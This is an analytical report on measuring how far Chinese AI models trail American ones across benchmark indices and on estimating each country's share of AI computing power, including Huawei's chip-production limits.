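CAISI can run the same tests on every model it wants to compare, but Epoch AI wants to compare models over many years, and most of them never took most of the tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by linking tests through the models they have in common. If models A and B both took one test, and B and C both took another, B's results make it possible to compare A with C. The paper used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of what a complete table would hold. Google DeepMind funded the work and some of its researchers took part, though Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the index itself as independent. The index keeps growing,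 with 41 benchmarks in the overview and over 50 in Rhodium Group's count.

The formula resembles CAISI's:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The formula needs an additional term, the slope α, because it predicts a model's average score on a whole benchmark rather than its chance of success on a single task. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope's effect with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML and ARC-AGI. As capability rises from 140 to 150, the expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which has a steeper slope. ARC-AGI therefore separates two models near that level better than WeirdML does, but it is worse at separating models far above or below that level, because they all score close to 100% or 0%.

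Before fitting its statistical model, Epoch AI rescales each benchmark so that random guessing scores zero. It includes only AI models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%. It then fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

The fitting is Bayesian, so it yields a range of plausible values for each model. Epoch AI publishes the average and a 90% credible interval, which has a 90% chance of containing the true value if the statistical model is right. The two models that fix the scale have no interval because their scores are set by definition. Every other model's interval shows the uncertainty in its position relative to those two.

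The two reference models give a rate for converting these intervals into months. They are 20 points apart and came out just under fourteen months apart, so the American frontier gained about 1.5 points a month between them. Epoch AI gave DeepSeek-V3.2, a model from December 2025, a score of 144.6, with an interval from 141.0 to 147.2. That interval spans about six points, or about four months of progress, so a reported drop in the lag from seven months to six is well within the noise.

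To measure the lag on a given day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese score and finds the last date on which the leading American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. By this method, Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023.

CAISI's comparison with GPT-5 counts the lag from the date when the United States first reached a level, whereas Epoch AI counts from the date when the United States moved past it. Suppose a Chinese model had come out at the end of April 2026 with exactly GPT-5's score. Counted from GPT-5's release in August 2025, the lag would be almost nine months. Epoch AI would count only from the date when an American model beat GPT-5 by more than a point. In its data from the end of 2025, Gemini 3 Pro did so on 18 November, so the lag would be a little over five months. Anyone writing a forecast question with a twelve-month threshold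 has to specify which convention applies.

A forecast based on these scores also has to specify which day's data count, because Epoch AI refits all the scores together when new results arrive. A model's score can therefore change even if nobody has tested it again. Ho and colleagues also note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the models would be the same.

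### Faults that these methods share

Developers can raise a score without making a model more capable in general. Test questions may end up in the training data, and *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers can also build practice tasks that closely mimic a public benchmark. American companies face this suspicion too. In 2025 critics accused Meta of training Llama 4 on test data, which Meta disputed. But Epoch AI cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise for benchmarks more aggressively. If so, public tests make China look closer to the US than it is.

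Held-out tests, whose questions or answers are not public, are the usual remedy, but they can still leak. The ARC-AGI-2 set that CAISI used is only "semi-private", since a few outside parties may have seen the tasks. Testing a closed model also normally requires sending the questions to the developer's own servers, whereas CAISI could run V4 on rented machines because its weights are public. Any leak through developers' servers would therefore tend to favour the American models.

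Scores also depend on how much computation a model may spend on each answer. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that V4-Flash, which has less than a fifth of V4 Pro's parameters, gets similar results on reasoning tasks when it has a larger budget for thinking. CAISI controlled the budgets in its evaluation, allowing up to a million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write), weighted by type, for each PortBench task. A budget fixed in dollars instead would give cheaper models more tokens or attempts, and would probably favour the Chinese models. Epoch AI has less control over budgets, because some of its scores come from developers or other testers who used their own settings.

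Public tests also miss models that laboratories have not released. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before it came out, according to Cloutier and colleagues, who estimate a delay of about 114 days for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. If American laboratories hold their finished models for four months and Chinese laboratories hold theirs for one, the lag between their finished models is three months longer than the lag between their public ones. Equal delays would cancel out, but nobody outside the companies knows the delays well enough to correct for them.

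Tests also become less useful as models approach perfect scores. On the three mathematics competitions in CAISI's set, the gap between V4 and GPT-5.5 depends on the last few questions, and errors in a test can make a perfect score impossible. A review that Stanford HAI cites estimated that 42% of the questions it examined in GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, were invalid. To keep the tests hard enough, Cloutier and colleagues use different benchmarks for each period of AI development, but the analyst then has to decide where each period begins and which tests define it. Kimi K3 ranks above Fable 5 on their latest set, yet they still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work.

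That preference points to a limit of any single score. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects that treating the gap as one distance hides which capabilities the models cover. V4, for example, is nearly level with GPT-5.5 in mathematics but far behind it in cyber security. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* scores four skills separately for a similar reason. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse, and no single ranking can fit both results. One number is still useful for forecasting, as long as readers don't take "eight months behind" to mean eight months behind in every skill.

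Finally, a lag measured from individual models grows by one day every day until the follower releases a better model, and then drops. A new American model immediately widens the gap in points but leaves the lag in months unchanged, unless the two countries had been level. If China's new best model matches a six-month-old American one, and its successor comes out four months later, the lag climbs from six months to ten and then falls, even though neither country has changed its pace.

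The release date of a single model could decide a question that resolves on 31 December 2027. A strong Chinese model would count if it were released on 29 December but not if it were released on 2 January. Averaging the lag over the last three months of the year would reduce this problem. Using CAISI's trend lines would too, but a line fitted through years of releases changes slowly when the pace of progress changes, and thirteen months may be too short for a real change to show.

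## The measured gap from 2023 to December 2026

American models have led the general capability indices since 2023. Since mid-2024, most estimates have put Chinese models between two and ten months behind. The estimates vary partly because both the models and the tests changed.

### From GPT-4 to the end of 2025

Epoch AI has the longest record of the gap. On its index, Chinese models lagged US models by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The longest lag came at the start of the record, when no Chinese model passed OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, until May 2024. The gap later shrank, but not steadily. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, which was then more than eight months old.

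Open-weight models looked closer. In October 2025, Epoch AI put them three months behind the best closed models on average, or about seven points on its index. That figure doesn't measure China's lag, because some of the best open-weight models in those years were American. By Raschka's count, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind the closed frontier when Meta published its weights in 2024.

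### The first half of 2026

Epoch AI's main finding held into 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had the highest score Epoch AI had published by May, at 159.4. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 finally passed o3 in January, and Kimi K2.6 reached 151.6 in April. K2.6's score falls between those of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, American models from November 2025, so it was about five months behind when it came out.

The same data gave an average open-weight lag of four months since January, or eight points. These two figures don't match well, because Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace eight points take almost seven months. Epoch AI also compares the eight points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Four months is probably at the low end of what these scores support.

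Other testers disagreed even about individual models. At the end of April, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) reported that Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro both scored 54 on the Intelligence Index, six points behind GPT-5.5, while DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 52. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* used V4 Pro's score to estimate that it was only 2.2 months behind the first closed model to do as well. CAISI estimated that V4 Pro was eight months behind.

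The gap in cyber security narrowed. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had found that open-weight models from January to September 2025 were six to ten months behind the frontier. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind.

The two ends of that newer range come from different kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The institute also tested models on "The Last Ones", in which a model must complete 32 successive steps to break into a simulated company network. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse on the network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber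 frontier itself, so V4 Pro's lag on that test must have been more than seven months, outside the headline range.

GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June, shows how much depends on the tester:

- **Intelligence Index:** yaroslavvb puts it 3.4 months behind, level with GPT-5.4.
- **Cyber security:** CAISI (2026) found it similar to Opus 4.6, a lag of four months.
- **All of CAISI's domains together:** It was similar to GPT-5.2, a lag of six months.
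- **The simulated network:** UK AISI's comparison with Opus 4.5 gives almost seven months.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. According to the newsletter Interconnects, it came third on the Intelligence Index, behind Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol. It was second on an index from the testing company Vals AI and first on Frontend Code Arena, where people vote on web interfaces written by models. These results prompted claims that month that the American lead was only a matter of weeks.

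A week after the release, the British and American institutes published a joint test that gave a very different picture. UK AISI / CAISI found that K3 reached, on average, step 17 of 32 on The Last Ones, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models completed it in six and seven.

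The institutes also ran ExploitBench, which tests how well a model can turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The Decoder reported that K3 scored 32.2% and the leading American models 76.2%. The most severe result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The best American models achieved it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and K3 on none.

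That zero is unlikely to be bad luck. If K3 had an independent 10% chance on each flaw, it would fail on all 41 only about 1% of the time. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks, so refusals don't explain the zero either. But all 41 flaws are in one piece of software, and the testers ran the American models without safeguards that ordinary customers can't switch off. The steps of the network attack may also differ in difficulty, so 17 of 32 steps doesn't mean that K3 is about half as capable.

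UK AISI had warned that open-weight models might not soon match the jump in cyber ability that came with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April. K3 came out three months after those models and was still far behind the best American models, so the warning looks justified.

K3 fell to ninth on the Intelligence Index by September, partly because of new American models. Artificial Analysis had also moved to version 4.3, which uses a different set of tests, so the fall does not reflect the models alone. Vals AI's results have a similar problem. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese report on work by the analyst firm RedMonk, puts K3 tenth on version 2 of the Vals Index in early September, but K3's second place in July may have been on an earlier version.

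Arena's front-end board is cleaner evidence, because it relies on votes and has no question set to replace. K3 had dropped from first to 22nd on it by the third week of November, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). Some of the models that passed it were Chinese, including Alibaba's Qwen4-Max in ninth place. Rank is also a poor measure of the gap between models, because several models with only slightly higher scores can push another down the list.

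At the start of September, the gap still looked small. The Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a report by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, that put the best open-weight model three points behind closed models on the Intelligence Index. Mozilla also used data from METR, a research nonprofit that rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take humans. On that measure, open-weight models were about 4.4 months behind, but the length of the tasks they could complete was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models.

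If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up about eleven months later, in summer 2027. The difference between two fitted growth rates is limited evidence for that projection. Mozilla also promotes open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy.

### A new test in October and new models in November

Artificial Analysis released version 5 of its Intelligence Index on 27 October. The new version widened the gap between the best closed and best open-weight model from 3 points to 12. For the first time, most of the score (60%) came from tests with private questions or held-out answers. The company dropped three tests, added two and revised three others.

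The extra nine points came from the change of test. ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026) points out that Chinese models had not become worse overnight. The increase suggests that the old index overstated Chinese models' abilities, but leaked questions may not be the only reason, because version 5 also gives more weight to long practical tasks.

Two tests that make up a quarter of the index account for up to 7.5 points of the 12-point gap, if the index is a plain weighted average. HLE-Diamond, which has 1,000 difficult academic questions, counts for 10% of the index. Moonshot's new Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37% on it and the overall leader, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 68%, a difference worth about 3.1 points. Terminal-Bench-Science, which has 70 research tasks that a model carries out on a computer, counts for 15%. K3.1 Pro scored 34% on it and the best American model scored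 63%, a difference worth at most 4.4 points.

The next change in the gap, unlike the previous one, came almost entirely from new American models, for reasons discussed in a later section. The late-November scores reported by Tom's Hardware were 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for K3.1 Pro, a gap of 18 points. The gap had grown by six points since October, because the leading score rose by seven points and K3.1 Pro's by one.

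Three of the 18 points depend on how much computation Fable 5.2 is allowed to use for each answer. Thezvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* reports that Fable 5.2 leads its American rivals only at its "max" setting. One setting lower, it scores 62, level with those rivals and 15 points ahead of K3.1 Pro. ITHome reports a larger effect for Opus 5.5, which gains 23 points between its lowest and highest settings while the cost per task rises from $0.98 to $10.04. At its lowest setting, Opus 5.5 would score about 35, well below K3.1 Pro, so the American lead on this index depends on using the expensive settings.

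Raschka avoided the change of version by using the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis designed to compare models from different years on one scale. On 3 December, Fable 5.2 scored 368 and K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, and it grew to 93 because no better open-weight model came out in the meantime.

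DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind the frontier when its weights came out, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind. Measured in days, each of these Chinese models came out closer to the frontier than the one before, even as the gap in points on the Intelligence Index grew. Both can be true because K3.1 Pro nearly caught up with the best American model of early September, and then Fable 5.2 moved the frontier well beyond it. K3.1 Pro's 64-day lag is also much shorter than the four months that Epoch AI had recorded as the shortest Chinese lag up to the end of 2025, although the two indices may rate K3.1 Pro differently.

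### The record in one table

| Date | Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–2025 | Epoch AI | Chinese and US models, general index | 7 months on average (4–14) |
| Jan–Sept 2025 | UK AISI | Open and closed models, cyber security | 6–10 months |
| Oct 2025 | Epoch AI | Open and closed models, general index | 3 months on average |
| April 2026 | Calculated from Epoch AI scores | Kimi K2.6 and US models, general index | 5 months |
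| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models, five domains | 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open and closed models, general index | 4 months on average |
| May 2026 | *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models, private tests | 8–10 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 and US models, all domains | 6 months |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | Open and closed models, cyber security | 4–7 months |
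| July 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3 and closed models, Progress Index | 3 months (95 days) |
| Sept 2026 | Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Open and closed models, task length | 4.4 months |
| Oct 2026 | Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* | Open and closed models, cyber security | 6–7 months |
| Dec 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models, Progress Index | 3 months (93 days) |

None of the 2026 estimates reaches the twelve months that would count as a frontier lead. Neighbouring rows use different tests, so the last column can't be read as a trend. For example, UK AISI's 4–7 months in July and Epoch AI's 6–7 months in October do not show that the cyber gap widened. Comparisons within one source are safer, but they point in different directions. The lag in UK AISI's estimates narrowed between 2025 and July 2026, as did Raschka's lags at release, while Epoch AI's average lag for open-weight models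 rose from three months to four.

### Converting an open-weight lag into a Chinese one

Most rows compare open models with closed ones. These comparisons are a fair guide to China's position in late 2026, but they can overstate its lag in two ways.

Moonshot offers its models to customers before it publishes the weights. Artificial Analysis had scored K3.1 Pro by 27 October, eight days before the weights came out. The earlier date is the relevant one for comparing countries, and it makes K3.1 Pro's lag at release at most 56 days instead of 64. For the same reason, the 12-point gap in October reflects the difference between the United States and China more than the difference between closed and open models. The best models anyone could download on 27 October, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 32, 26 points behind Opus 5.5.

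A comparison of open models also leaves out closed Chinese models such as Qwen4-Max, which ranked eight places above K3.1 Pro on Arena's front-end board in November. If Qwen4-Max is also stronger overall, China's lag is shorter than Raschka's 93 days.

### Where the gap is widest

Chinese models are usually further behind on private tests and on agentic (long, multi-step) ones. CAISI found a larger gap on agentic tests when it compared Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot's best model of November 2025, with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Kimi scored 89.3% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, against the best American score of 90.2%, and it came first on one mathematics competition. But it solved only 56% of software tasks on SWE-Bench Verified, against 67%, and 40% of the hacking exercises on Cybench, against 73.5%.

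The pattern has exceptions. In October, K3.1 Pro scored 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, an agentic test, the highest of any model. FrontierCode 2.0 is a private agentic test of whether a project's maintainers would accept a model's code. Opus 5.5 came first on it, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28%, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 25.7%. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in cyber security than overall, the reverse of its result for V4 Pro. The gap also appears outside agentic work. On a visual test that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, Epoch AI put open-weight models about seven months behind.

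Some of the gap on private tests may come from how testers run the models. *How far behind are open models?* notes that they often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies that promise not to keep the questions. Faults in a host's set-up can lower a model's score and make it look further behind than it is.

In the third week of November, Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's overall board, which ranks models by user preference, with 1527. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3, was 22nd with 1488. The 39-point gap was the same as in March. The lag in time was long, since no Chinese model on the board had matched the 1503 scored by Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released more than nine months earlier, in February.

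That figure deserves little weight because Arena ratings no longer track capability closely among the top models. Voters rated K3.1 Pro no higher than K3, and Fable 5.2 no higher than Opus 4.6, even though Fable 5.2 leads both of Artificial Analysis's indices.

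## Measuring each country's share of computing power

The newest estimate of compute shares puts the United States just above the 70% threshold for dominance. Since 2022, 72% of new AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

Analysts estimate each country's share of computing power by counting AI chips, converting them to a common unit, assigning them to countries and dividing each country's total by the world total. The choices they make can shift the result by several percentage points, which is enough to put the United States above or below 70%.

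### Counting the chips

Nobody keeps a complete register of AI chips, so analysts work from partial records. In its oldest count, Epoch AI adds up the clusters (large groups of connected chips) that it can identify from public information. Its spring 2025 shares, 75% for the United States and 15% for China, come from this count. The Federal Reserve (2026) uses the same data but treats the Chinese figures as a lower bound, because they cover only verified systems and China discloses little about its computing infrastructure.

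A second count uses sales figures and company disclosures to estimate who owns the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* says that the figure for China leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI separately estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025 (the median estimate, in a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million). Buyers worldwide had bought the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by then, so including smuggled chips would add about three percentage points to China's share at the median and eight at the top of the range.

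The 72% figure comes from a third count, based on customs records and estimates of China's own chip production. Customs records have gaps too, but analysts can compare the importing country's records with the exporting country's. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

Another way to estimate a country's compute is to start from the work its chips do. In April 2026, the newsletter ChinaTalk published two estimates of China's total compute by writers who had not shared their numbers with each other. One tallied shipments, smuggling, domestic production and foreign cloud access, and arrived at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. The other, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, added up the compute needed for Chinese chatbots, business software, surveillance, model training and other uses, which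 came to 558,000 H100-equivalents. It then assumed that only 20% of China's chips are operating at any moment, which raises the estimate to 2.8 million.

The close match is weak evidence that either number is right, because the writer considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible for the share of chips in operation. That range would give totals from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million.

### Converting chips to H100-equivalents

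AI chips differ so much in speed that a simple count is misleading. The usual conversion divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, which is about 2,000 trillion. Huawei's Ascend 950DT performs about 1,000 trillion, so it counts as half an H100. An 8-bit operation uses numbers stored as eight binary digits. With fewer digits, a chip calculates faster but less precisely.

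The choice of precision affects the result, because newer chips are especially fast at 4-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's B300 can perform 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations per second. The H100 has no 4-bit mode, and its peak is 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so comparing peak operations makes one B300 worth almost seven H100s. Epoch AI, in its study of Huawei's chips, instead uses "total processing power", which multiplies the number of operations per second by the number of bits. On that measure, a B300 is worth 3.4 H100s (13,500 × 4 divided by 2,000 × 8).

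Which figure is fairer depends on how much AI work developers can do in 4-bit arithmetic. The United States has most of the newest chips, which have a 4-bit mode, so its effective share rises if developers can do much of their work that way. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that the American compute advantage would shrink to between 1.2 and 6.7 times if Nvidia could sell China unlimited numbers of H200s, an older chip that lacks the 4-bit mode. The size of the remaining advantage would depend on Chinese demand and on how widely developers adopt 4-bit arithmetic.

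Peak arithmetic speed also ignores memory and the connections between chips, which often limit a model's speed when serving users. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index of how many long agentic tasks a chip can handle at once. By this measure, world capacity grew 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026, while peak 8-bit capacity grew 2.6 times. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B300, supplied 73% of the agentic capacity but 50% of the peak capacity, according to the Russian-language article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). China can get Blackwell chips only by renting or smuggling them, so its share would probably be lower on this index than in H100-equivalents. However, when Epoch AI checked the index by running Kimi K3, the newest Blackwell system reached only about half the predicted speed.

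Measuring computing power by electrical capacity would favour China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of power for its computers, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. OpenAI's data centres had about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent at the end of 2025. Calculating shares from power capacity would therefore give Huawei's chips almost twice the weight they get in H100-equivalents.

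### Location, ownership and use

Oracle, an American company, has a data centre in Batam, Indonesia, whose tenants are probably Chinese, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. An analyst would count the centre's chips towards Indonesia's share by location, America's by ownership and probably China's by use.

Epoch AI's cluster and customs counts are based on location. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that a cluster's location does not determine who uses it, because customers can rent many clusters remotely. Counting by ownership has the same weakness, because most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

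The United States has already passed the 70% threshold if computing power is counted by who owns it. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This figure excludes all other American owners, including SpaceX.

China's share is higher when computing power is counted by who uses it. In October 2026, IFP estimated that China had access to 4.6 million H100-equivalents, including 1 million rented abroad, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. ChinaTalk's November estimate is similar, with rented chips making up about a fifth of China's supply. They make up a third of the compute China can use to train the most advanced models, because they tend to be in much larger clusters than Chinese-made chips.

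### The world total and the yearly additions

The last step is to divide by the world total, which depends on whether chips count from the day they are sold or the day they start running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that buyers had acquired about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were running by then if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six.

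A country's share can also be measured across all existing chips or only those added in the latest year. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that reproduces Epoch AI's customs estimates, puts the American share of new compute at 60% to 63% a year from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. The table combines these percentages with rough world totals from Epoch AI's other figures.

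| Period | New compute worldwide (million H100-equivalents) | US share of it | US total at end of period (millions) | US share of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To end of 2024 | 6.7 | about 62% | 4.1 | 62% |
| 2025 | 13.3 | 72% | 13.7 | 69% |
| First half of 2026 | 11 | 78% | 22.3 | 72% |

The result for mid-2026 matches Epoch AI's 72%, so the totals are probably roughly right. They imply that the US share of computing power by location did not pass 70% until 2026.

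The customs count also casts doubt on the older cluster figures. In May 2025 the cluster count put the American share at about 75%, when the customs count would have put it at about 65%. The difference may arise because companies in the United States announce their data centres more openly than those elsewhere. Within the customs data, the American share rose by about ten points between the end of 2024 and mid-2026. The apparent fall from 75% to 72% comes from comparing the cluster count with the customs count.

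The world total reached about 31 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the total grew at the same pace, it reached about 39 million by the end of September. IFP's estimate of 4.6 million would then be 12% of the world's compute, or 9% without the chips rented abroad. The 9% figure is close to Epoch AI's separate estimate of 10%.

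| Source | Date of data | What it counts | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, clusters | May 2025 | Publicly known clusters, by location | about 75% | 15% |
| Epoch AI, owners | End of 2025 | Chips owned by five American companies | at least 71% | not given |
| Epoch AI, customs | 2022 to June 2026 | Chips delivered, by location | 72% | about 10% |
| Calculated from IFP | October 2026 | Compute that China can use | not given | about 12% |
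| Chinese white paper | Cited in 2025 | "Intelligent computing capacity" | 31% | 39% |

### Why the Chinese white paper disagrees

The white paper mentioned earlier, from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), gives figures that are hard to reconcile with any count of chips. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies already owned 63% of the world's AI compute in early 2024. For the United States to have only 31% by location, at least half of those companies' chips would have to be in other countries.

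Part of the explanation may be that Chinese institutions count different machines in different units. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso 2025) reports that China's target for national computing capacity in 2025 was 300 exaflops of 32-bit arithmetic. (An exaflop is a billion billion operations per second.) Analysts outside China usually count 8-bit operations on AI chips. The United States publishes no national total, so anyone comparing the two countries has to estimate American capacity.

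Inc. Russia reports a newer official figure of 1,882 exaflops for China's AI infrastructure but does not give its numerical precision. An H100's speed roughly halves each time the number of bits doubles. The figure would equal 0.9 million H100s if it refers to 8-bit arithmetic, 1.9 million if 16-bit and 3.8 million if 32-bit.

The official figure of 1,882 exaflops is no reason to think that estimates based on chip counts have missed a large hidden reserve, since even the 32-bit reading falls short of IFP's 4.6 million. Inc. Russia infers a vast "dark pool" of computing power that Western analysts can't see, because the official figure is about 6,000 times China's capacity on the Top500 list of supercomputers. But the Top500 ranks machines on scientific calculations and omits most commercial AI data centres.

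### Huawei's chips and Huawei's compute

The market research firm IDC counted 572,000 Huawei and 678,000 Nvidia accelerators (AI chips) shipped in China in the first half of 2026. These counts understate Nvidia's worldwide lead in computing power, because Nvidia sells most of its chips outside China and its best ones are far more powerful than Huawei's. Epoch AI's estimates of worldwide production in 2026 reflect both differences.

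| | Huawei | Nvidia | Huawei as a share of Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 25% |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 0.59 | 3.9 | 15% |
| Total H100-equivalents | 0.88 million | 23 million | 3.8% |

China received 18% of the world's AI chips between 2022 and mid-2026, but less than 10% of the computing power.

Epoch AI also estimates that Huawei's output could be about 1% of Nvidia's in 2028, assuming that Huawei uses only high-bandwidth memory made in China. On the same assumption, the figure for 2026 would be about 0.5%, so domestic production is gaining on Nvidia. The 4% estimate is not comparable with these figures because it includes chips made with foreign memory and with ordinary, slower memory.

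The 1% figure is probably too low as a forecast of Huawei's total output, because half of its 2026 chips use ordinary memory and it could keep making such chips. Huawei's published plans to 2029 don't show it doing so, but Epoch AI accepts that a severe shortage could change those plans. Using assumptions generous to Huawei, CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* forecasts that the company's output will be 2% of Nvidia's in 2027.

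Other Chinese chip designers, including Cambricon, Baidu and Alibaba, are also increasing production, but they compete with Huawei for the same memory. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of the high-bandwidth memory from China's main producer, CXMT, in 2026 and 70% in 2027. With those shares, the other companies' combined output would be less than half of Huawei's domestic output, unless they use different memory or get more computing power out of each gigabyte.

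### What limits Chinese production

**Lithography.** Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, can't buy the EUV machines that TSMC uses, and Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese versions until after 2030. SMIC can partly make up for this by printing each layer in several passes on older machines, but that is slower and more expensive. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used to make Nvidia's newest chips.

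**Yield.** A chip with a serious defect is useless, and larger chips are more likely to have one. If defects are scattered evenly, the fraction of good chips is

Y = e^(−DA)

where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the chip's area. Heffernan, in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, cites an estimate from CNAS that 26% of SMIC's 7-nanometre chips work, against 90% at TSMC.

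The formula helps explain why Huawei shrank the two pieces of silicon, called dies, in each of its chips this year. Each die went from about 665 to 400 square millimetres. If 26% of the larger dies worked, about 44% of the smaller ones would. Huawei therefore gets more working silicon from each wafer, but less computing power from each chip.

**High-bandwidth memory** is the tightest limit in 2026. AI chips need memory that supplies data fast enough to keep them busy, and manufacturers make it by stacking memory dies. Chinese firms bought more than 10 million foreign stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out this year.

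CXMT has begun to make high-bandwidth memory of a type that South Korean companies started shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. Of the 1.5 million chips that Epoch AI expects from Huawei this year, about 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 use ordinary memory, and the rest use foreign high-bandwidth memory that Huawei stockpiled or smugglers brought in.

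Huawei's memory shortage should ease, but more memory alone would not let it catch up with Nvidia, whose chips will improve in the meantime. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei can get from Chinese producers and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, for a total gap of about 200 times. In its estimate for 2028, Nvidia has 11 times the memory and gets 9 times the computing power from each gigabyte, so the gap is still about 100 times.

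The gap is narrower for work that depends on moving data quickly. Measured in memory bandwidth, Huawei's output from domestic memory is 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028. Huawei's next system also links 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in a standard Nvidia rack, although data moving between distant chips must pass through shared connections that can become congested. Epoch AI thinks these larger systems could narrow the gap in practice but has not seen enough results to say by how much. Huawei's software is a disadvantage. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips with help from the company's engineers, but couldn't complete a run and went back to Nvidia.

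### What a national share buys

A large national total of computing power helps a country reach the frontier only if one developer can use much of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 10% to 15% of the compute then operating worldwide. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories at Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the worldwide total. The rest went to other work, such as cloud customers' projects and Instagram's recommendation systems.

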